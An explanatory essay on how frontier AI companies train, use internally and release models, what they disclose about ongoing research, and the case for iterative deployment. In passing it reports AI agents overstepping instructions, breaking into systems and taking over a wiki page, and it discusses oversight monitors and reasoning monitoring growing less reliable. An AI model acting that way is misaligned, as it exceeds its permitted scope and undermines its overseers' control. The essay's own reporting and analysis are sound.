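# Continuous AI capability research and how companies justify releasing new capabilities

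## How AI companies develop, use and release models

Frontier companies train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They do capability research all year round, which is work to make models able to do more rather than to make them safer. They seldom say when they will train or finish the next model, and usually announce it on the day customers can start using it.

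Companies that keep developing and releasing more capable models argue, among other things, that society adapts better to a series of modest steps than to one large one, and that a company that held back would let a competitor take the lead. Some critics want companies to keep their strongest models out of general use, while others want the research to slow down or stop. The disputed decisions are made at several points in a model's development and use, many of them before the public knows about the model.

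### The stages of development

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical settings called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, so that the network produces the right output more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a series of stages, from gathering data to updating the finished product.

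Experiments come before the main training run. A company cannot afford to repeat its largest run with different settings, so its researchers try out ideas on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a worked case. The researchers fitted a curve to a set of small runs:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and C is the computing power used in training. The constants a, b and c are estimated from the small runs, and c is the loss that remains however much computing power the company adds. Each small run used at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. A similar extrapolation predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models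 had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the company feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data that staff have already collected and filtered. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is poor at responding to what a user wants.

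Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then reward it for good outputs. Sometimes people judge which outputs are good, but in mathematics and programming an automatic check can often do this. Teams alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Since the start of 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question, so a company can often offer a better model without a new pretraining run.

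Engineers then build the model into a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The company may give the system to its own staff, which is called internal deployment, or offer it to outsiders. After release, the company monitors how people use the system, fixes faults and trains the model further.

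AI companies test models for safety during much of their development, use and release. Staff and invited outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red teaming, and check whether the model could help with things like weapons or cyberattacks.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before it proceeds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment.

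A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers help with biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. It rates the catastrophic risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "low"; the company had earlier rated this risk "very low".

In practice, these stages overlap. When Anthropic announced a major release on 9 June 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it already told customers to expect more capable models "in the coming months". The system card for version 5.1 followed on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in the same month as the 5.2 launch. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that plan when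 he announced a delay of at least six weeks, to January; *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

Before managers decide whether to release a model, they have already decided whether to start a large training run, how much computing power to give it, and when and for what purposes employees may use the result. Some models are never sold in the form that first shows a new ability. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

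### The forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. It places release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open.

| Form | Who can use the model | Place on the gradient | Can the company reverse it? |
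|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Fully closed | Yes, by releasing the model later |
| Restricted release | Organisations or people the company selects | Gated access, usually hosted or through an API | Yes, as long as the model stays on servers the company controls |
| Public release | Customers or the general public | Hosted or API access | Yes, by withdrawing access |
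| Open-weight release | Anyone who can download the weights and has the hardware to run them | Downloadable or fully open | No |

A company decides whom to give access to a model separately from how to deliver it. It can limit who may use a hosted model and cut off users who break the rules. It can also try to limit who may download a model's weights, but Solaiman calls this unreliable because recipients can pass the files on. In a fully open release, the developer publishes the weights along with the training data, code and other components that outsiders would need to study or rebuild the system.

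Staged release lets a company decide in steps how much of a model to make available. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms between releases. In 2022 Stability AI similarly planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

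A company can also release one model in two forms at once. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that passed queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, which happened on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. It gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

A company can stop new use of a hosted model by withdrawing it, but this doesn't undo all the effects of the release. People keep the text and code they obtained from the model, and some may have trained other models on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this technique, called distillation, as a way for capabilities to spread even from models whose weights stay private. If the weights are open, the company cannot withdraw the model at all, and users can remove its safeguards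 and run it where nobody monitors it.

### An example: GPT-4

OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in August 2022 and kept changing the model until shortly before its release about seven months later. That same month, it began recruiting outside specialists to probe the model, and it eventually engaged more than 50, in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and law. They tested early versions, some of which would answer requests for dangerous advice. Guided by their findings, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more such requests, built classifiers to help detect misuse, and reduced the model's tendency to state falsehoods.

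OpenAI also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. On 10 March 2023, OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version. It released the model on 14 March, according to the survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023).

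During those seven months, OpenAI's staff and the invited testers could use GPT-4, while the public had access only to ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and then ran on a version of the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI gave its own account of the August date, the testing and the risks in the system card that accompanied GPT-4's release. It still left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety.

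Some of this has changed. Amodei's announcement gave the public the start date of a pretraining run in advance, which nobody outside OpenAI had for GPT-4. Anthropic now publishes risk reports separately from its system cards. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it shared a private version of one report and other unpublished data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly as much access as an employee. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and submit summaries of the risks from internal use.

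Practices vary considerably between developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of system cards and similar documents as uneven.

### Use inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment differs from development because the system is already doing useful work. It may be the same model that customers later receive, but employees often use it under different conditions. Some companies give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may read the company's private code, change its experimental code and start its training runs, which a public chatbot cannot do. The company can also update an internal system more often,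 because no customers depend on a stable version.

When models were mainly good for conversation, a company gained little for its research by using one early, but this changed once models became useful for programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the company's engineers were producing roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The share depends on which code is counted. Kwon and Casper, writing months earlier, cite a statement by Amodei that AI wrote about 90% of internal code. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies.

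More code does not necessarily mean faster research, and METR tried to measure the research directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing, employee surveys and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

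The figure of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are a limited part of research. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model was still well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

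Internal deployment thus affects the public even when the public cannot use the model. Kwon and Casper describe it as "upstream" of external deployment, since a model that speeds up research today helps determine which models go on sale later, and how soon. Companies expect the effect to grow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a post covered by Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that each version of Claude might eventually build the next without human involvement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

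## What companies keep private about ongoing research, and why

Companies publish a good deal about a model once they launch it but usually far less while they are building it. Every large company has departed from this practice at some point, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went further than before by publishing measurements of their own research.

### What companies usually say

Companies do not routinely announce that a large training run has begun. When they mention one, they tend to leave out the exact date and the size. Google said in May 2023 that its first Gemini model was still in training, seven months before releasing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that the company was training Llama 3. In May 2024, OpenAI said only that it had "recently begun" to train its next frontier model. Elon Musk has been more specific about his company xAI. In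 July 2024 he announced, on the day it began, that training had started on a new cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis. Amodei's notice of Anthropic's next run was also unusual, because it came in advance.

Outsiders seldom learn when a training run ended until after the release, as with GPT-4, so they infer the dates from hints. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) tried this for OpenAI in *gw's Shortform*. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimated that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, compared this with outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, and guessed that OpenAI had fixed an old problem with pretraining and then scaled up quickly. gw offers this as a hypothesis for others to improve on.

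Companies usually publish test scores on launch day, for the finished model and on tests they have chosen. They rarely publish scores for versions still under development, or pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges this about the industry in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Companies mention internal use mostly in passing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects some examples. Anthropic wrote that its staff had used its Mythos model widely late in its development. OpenAI wrote that its researchers had used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run. These remarks leave out how much computing power went to internal work, how long the models ran without human guidance, and what share of their changes a person reviewed. Charnock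 and colleagues want developers to disclose all three.

Most companies are just as vague about planned releases, and Anthropic's "in the coming months" is typical.

Companies also limit what their researchers may publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had tightened its internal review. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the laboratory had also blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4. Meta was more open when it released Llama 3 in 2024. It published the largest model's size, the amount of training data and the number of chips, all of which OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. But Meta also released the weights, so anyone who downloaded them could have worked out the size.

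### OpenAI's target dates

OpenAI made its most specific public commitment about future research in October 2025, when Altman gave dates for two automated research systems. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also called these goals the core of the company's research programme.

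On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under people's direction and can do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". The company kept the March 2028 date for the automated researcher and reported "strong progress" towards it.

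In the report, OpenAI disclosed much more about daily work inside the company than it usually had. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company notes that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period.

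Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result, and that most of the evidence concerned spending and volume. The second point is fair for the headline numbers, which measure how much researchers use agents rather than the quality of the agents' work. OpenAI did publish some evidence on quality, using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction. However, four to eight hours is well short of "a few days", and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI has met the first target by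 its own definition and measurements, and no outside body has assessed the result.

OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November, with measurements of how researchers spend their time, how the cost of agents compares with the cost of staff, and how the company's models score on a general capability index. Now that the reports are a series, it is harder for OpenAI to stop publishing them if the results become embarrassing.

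### The perplexity figures

Four days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a number that companies had mostly kept private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the pace at which companies train better predictors of text is key to understanding AI progress, and that developers should compare their models on this measure. He wants the measure to inform shared limits on development.

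A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens in the passage, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. The figure is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling formula for GPT-4, and lower is better.

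Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, and their average, 0.92, is the model's log-perplexity. A better model that gives 50% each time scores 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this number, or about 2.5 for the first model and 2 for the second. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

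According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These gains compound because a passage's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the true text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

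OpenAI measured all 13 models in the post on the same data, which came from its own code and was kept out of training. The company had also used its internal code in 2023 to predict GPT-4's loss, but the comparison across generations was new. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

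Competitors can learn a lot from what Pachocki published. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months. This is a crude extrapolation from a few models, and OpenAI has not promised a date, but competitors can make the same estimate. Pachocki acknowledges that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he considers this less important than the urgency of shared safety measures.

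The figures also cover only pretraining, and much of the recent progress came later in development. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, but its pretraining loss was barely better.

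Comparing companies is even harder because models that divide text into tokens differently get different scores on the same passage. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI describes the test dataset as small. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test because the data are private.

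Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, even if nobody could compare them across companies at first. Anthropic did so on 4 December, when Kaplan published its pretraining loss curve, describing this as a response in kind to Pachocki. Kaplan also set out the advantages and drawbacks of using loss to pace development.

### Results from unreleased models

Sometimes the public learns that a stronger model exists because it has done something remarkable. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a model the company had not yet released to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that the news alarmed many AI researchers, who reasoned that a system able to do this could probably also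 improve the design and training of AI models. Pachocki's post appeared two days later, at least partly in response.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by its unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate is very high for open problems, but it gives a different impression from the manuscripts alone, and outsiders can calculate it only because they know how many problems the model attempted.

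Results like these set a minimum for what an unreleased model can do. They give little information about how often the model fails, how it behaves unsupervised, or how the company is using it before release. The company also chooses which results to publish and when, so a striking proof may appear long before outsiders can examine the model's hacking ability.

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.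 Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

The public could not check any of this directly. However, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The case clearly shows the difference between what a company tells the public and what it tells the authorities.

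### The reasons for silence

Competition is the reason companies give most openly. OpenAI cited it to explain why it withheld details about GPT-4, and in its September report it promised to remain transparent while protecting "proprietary information". The concern is real, since details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its strategy. Charnock and colleagues also give the example of a rival that learns of a new pretraining run well before release.

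Even percentages can reveal how a company divides its computing power. OpenAI reported that after it restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August, their share of certain training workloads fell by 59.2% within a week, while other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Readers can calculate from these three figures that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power for those workloads.

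But the competitive argument for secrecy is stronger for some information than for others. Disclosing a training method could let a rival copy months of work, while a start date reveals less, and rivals may already have guessed it from executives' remarks, as gw did. Most such facts also lose commercial value over time, so competition usually supports delaying disclosure rather than withholding it permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves that they would have kept secret under a strict version of the argument.

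Security is the best reason for withholding some details but a poor reason for withholding others. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their cryptographic methods, attackers could have used them before banks and governments replaced the affected systems. Descriptions of a company's safeguards can help outsiders evade them, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, could also exploit those descriptions. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing the month a training run ended or the number of experiments per researcher.

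Another worry is that news of progress will spur rivals. Charnock and colleagues argue that if one company reveals it has moved a large share of its computing power to automated research, others may feel compelled to do the same. This is plausible, but companies do not apply the reasoning consistently. Anthropic made public a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which shows competitors that a much stronger model exists at least as clearly as a training schedule would. Secrecy can also spur rivals if they assume the worst. In the one recent test, which was small, OpenAI published its loss curve and Anthropic published its own within two weeks. It is unknown whether either company also sped up its research because of what it learned.

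Release schedules are uncertain. Musk said in 2024 that xAI's Grok 3 would arrive by the end of the year, but the company released it in February 2025. Meta previewed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 while still training it, and the Wall Street Journal reported a month later that the company had postponed the release. Anthropic's training delay is another example. A company that gives a firm date may disappoint customers or feel pressure to release a model before it is ready. That risk is a good reason to give a range or call a date "plausible", as Altman did, but not to withhold things that have already happened, such as the start of a training run or the score of a model in internal use.

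Duties to investors are more complicated, and they have mattered more since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, were already listed. US securities law does not generally require listed companies to announce every important development immediately. It does penalise misleading statements, and it forbids companies to give important information only to selected investors or analysts. Lawyers therefore have reason to be wary of forecasts, especially around an initial public offering, when the usual legal protection for forward-looking statements does not apply. But the law mainly affects how a company discloses a plan. Amodei, for example, announced the training delay to everyone at once, soon after Anthropic's shares went on sale.

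Companies also keep research private because disclosure can be embarrassing, though they seldom give this as a justification. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may attract criticism from the public or regulators if it admits that its models work with little human oversight. The paper that Google DeepMind reportedly stopped would have made the company's model look worse than a rival's. According to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, evidence emerged in September 2026 that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. A company may need time to investigate such an event, but competition and uncertain schedules do not explain why OpenAI failed to disclose it.

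### What companies can tell a regulator

Most of these reasons are much weaker when the audience is a regulator. A regulator doesn't sell models, so it has no commercial use for a company's training methods. If a company gives it a schedule in confidence, competitors learn nothing that might make them speed up, and officials can work with an estimate that later changes. The securities rule against selective disclosure is aimed at people likely to trade on the information, not at a safety agency receiving it in confidence. Embarrassment is no justification, since finding bad practice is part of a regulator's job. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reporting cannot protect a company from this, but argue that the company benefits from finding problems before they become incidents.

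Security can be a reason to withhold a dangerous method even from a regulator, because a spy could steal any additional copy and an agency may protect its files less well than the company does. But regulators rarely need the method itself. They can often do their work if they know that a discovery was made and which systems it affects, and have some way to confirm the claim. If they need more, they can inspect the material on the company's premises without taking a copy.

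Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public summaries, some of them after a short delay, and giving auditors and regulators the sensitive details under confidentiality agreements or in private reports. Developers would report test scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. California and the European Union already require some reporting on internal use, but their rules don't specify which facts a company must disclose.

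Anthropic's dealings with METR in October 2026 show the difference between withholding information from the public and withholding it from an assessor. METR, a non-profit, had agreed to keep some material out of its public report. According to Kahn, Anthropic barred METR from publishing the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms, and from assessing how the company divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic could defend the first restriction on competitive grounds, because rivals would read the report. The second withheld information from METR itself, even though METR was already handling other confidential data. AI safety experts criticised Anthropic for both restrictions.

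OpenAI went further in principle in its September report, calling for a legal requirement that companies, itself included, publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. It argued that transparency about particular risks and incidents is "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the companies (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Until such a requirement exists, OpenAI can choose what to measure and when to stop publishing the results.

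## The case for regular public release

OpenAI argues that nobody, including the company, can fully understand a model until people use it. This is the main argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models in modest steps so that the company learns from their use and society has time to adapt. OpenAI has made this case more often and at greater length than any other company, and it used an early version of the argument to guide the release of GPT-2.

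### GPT-2 and staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and published a much smaller version. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss how to publish such work.

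In May OpenAI turned this into a plan for staged release, and began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning or findings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could make deception and spam cheaper |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a comparable model |
| August | 774 million | Readers found the text almost as credible as real journalism |
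| November | 1.5 billion | The last step added little credibility, and no strong evidence of misuse had appeared |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his copy in open defiance of OpenAI's policy. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same.

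When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the previous version's 6.72, a small difference that made the company more willing to publish.

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI concluded staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating. The evidence supports the partnerships more clearly. The partners got the full version of the model before the public did and studied it directly, measuring how convincing its text was and demonstrating the propaganda risk. The main evidence from public use was the lack of reported harm.

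### How OpenAI's argument developed

Four years later the company applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, Altman argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". He wrote that releasing weaker systems first would help society avoid having only "one shot to get it right", and that wide access would spread power and bring more people into research. But he also wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits.

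By 2025 OpenAI was more confident about releasing its systems, because it now saw AGI as one point in a long series of improving systems. On this view, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with the view that AGI will arrive in a sudden leap, in which case developers can learn little about it from today's systems and should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the excessive caution that went with the sudden-leap view.

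Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected to this history. According to The Decoder, he argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. OpenAI's 2019 posts support him, since the company wrote that it staged the release to let people assess each version before the next. He also thought the new statement shifted the burden of proof. As he read it, OpenAI would release a model unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

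In 2026 the company took back some of that burden. In a September interview, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. But he has kept the central argument. At the DealBook summit on 18 November, he said that the only known way to make the technology safe was to confront reality, and described recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents as lessons, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting.

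### Failures that tests miss

OpenAI's best recent evidence that use reveals problems tests miss comes from a model that was not available to the public. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a system built to work alone for long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it kept trying where earlier models had given up, and sometimes overstepped its instructions in ways that existing tests had not caught. Staff paused access and turned the failures into new tests. They also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that assesses whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately. When they replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the actions the safeguards still missed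 to be low in severity, and restored limited access.

The company concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence for gradual deployment inside a company, but it doesn't show that a company must release a model publicly to find its faults. Defenders of public release can answer that a company's staff are a poor sample of its users, because customers try tasks that no employee would think of and paid testers can only imitate a criminal's determination to cause harm.

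A restricted release can supply some of that variety. After pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then opened it to the public in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not specify them, so outsiders can't tell whether the partners' experience led to any of the changes. Judging how much public use adds to a restricted release requires looking at the record of deployed models.

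### Small steps and survivable failures

If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse than those the company has already handled. The company can correct or withdraw a hosted model when something goes wrong. Altman said of the record so far that "it has gone better than people thought it was going to go" in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

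However, small steps alone barely reduce the total risk. Suppose one large jump in capability carries a 10% chance of a disaster that nobody can undo. Ten smaller steps, each with a 1% chance, carry a combined risk of 9.6%. Nearly all the benefit has to come from what the company learns between steps, and it can learn from a failure only if people can still correct it. They usually can after a scam or an ordinary hack, but they might not be able to after an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control over an AI system.

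OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that society should "accept bounded risks" in return for the benefits of AI, but not "the really catastrophic risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). It is difficult to know before release which kind of risk a model carries. OpenAI's argument requires that laboratory tests miss enough to make real use necessary, but can still rule out catastrophe in advance.

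These requirements are compatible while models are weak. A test can show that a model knows too little to help anyone make a pathogen, even if it can't predict the many smaller ways the model will mislead people. But once a model knows enough to help, the company has to rely on its safeguards and on the model's own behaviour, which are much harder to test.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist expects capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones within a few years (Pachocki, 2026). He also reports that one of the company's main safety checks, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, is becoming less reliable. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His warning concerns training more than release, but it weakens the assumption that each model will resemble the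 last closely enough for lessons from one release to apply to the next. OpenAI had already called such lessons "useful but not definitive" in its 2025 statement.

Some harms may also build up without any single failure to learn from. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that competition will push people to give AI systems more and more authority because each transfer works well locally. A company that watches for incidents could miss this, since every step would look like a success.

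### Time for society to adapt

Schools, banks and legislatures cannot prepare for abilities they have never heard of. OpenAI argued in 2023 that people need to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks personally while "the stakes are relatively low". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies introduced traffic laws, driving licences, seat belts and crash tests.

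The comparison is helpful, but it also shows how slow adaptation can be. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. Solaiman notes that research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. If a company releases its next model before anyone has studied the current one, the public sees each step but has little time to respond to it. The argument therefore supports releasing models in stages with enough time between them for people to adapt, which a fast schedule may not allow.

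Companies could also inform people about a model without releasing it, by publishing measurements or demonstrating it to officials. This would help specialists, but it would probably persuade fewer people than direct use. Technical papers on earlier language models attracted far less attention than ChatGPT did in 2022.

### The gap between internal and public models

A company that keeps improving its models without releasing them gains abilities that others cannot use and may not know about. When it does release a model, society faces a larger jump in capability. Altman's main concern is concentrated power. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, he said at a 2026 summit in India that concentrating AI in one company or country would be ruinous. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, describes an interview in which he also rejected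 the idea that one laboratory should hold the technology and share out the gains, calling it "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

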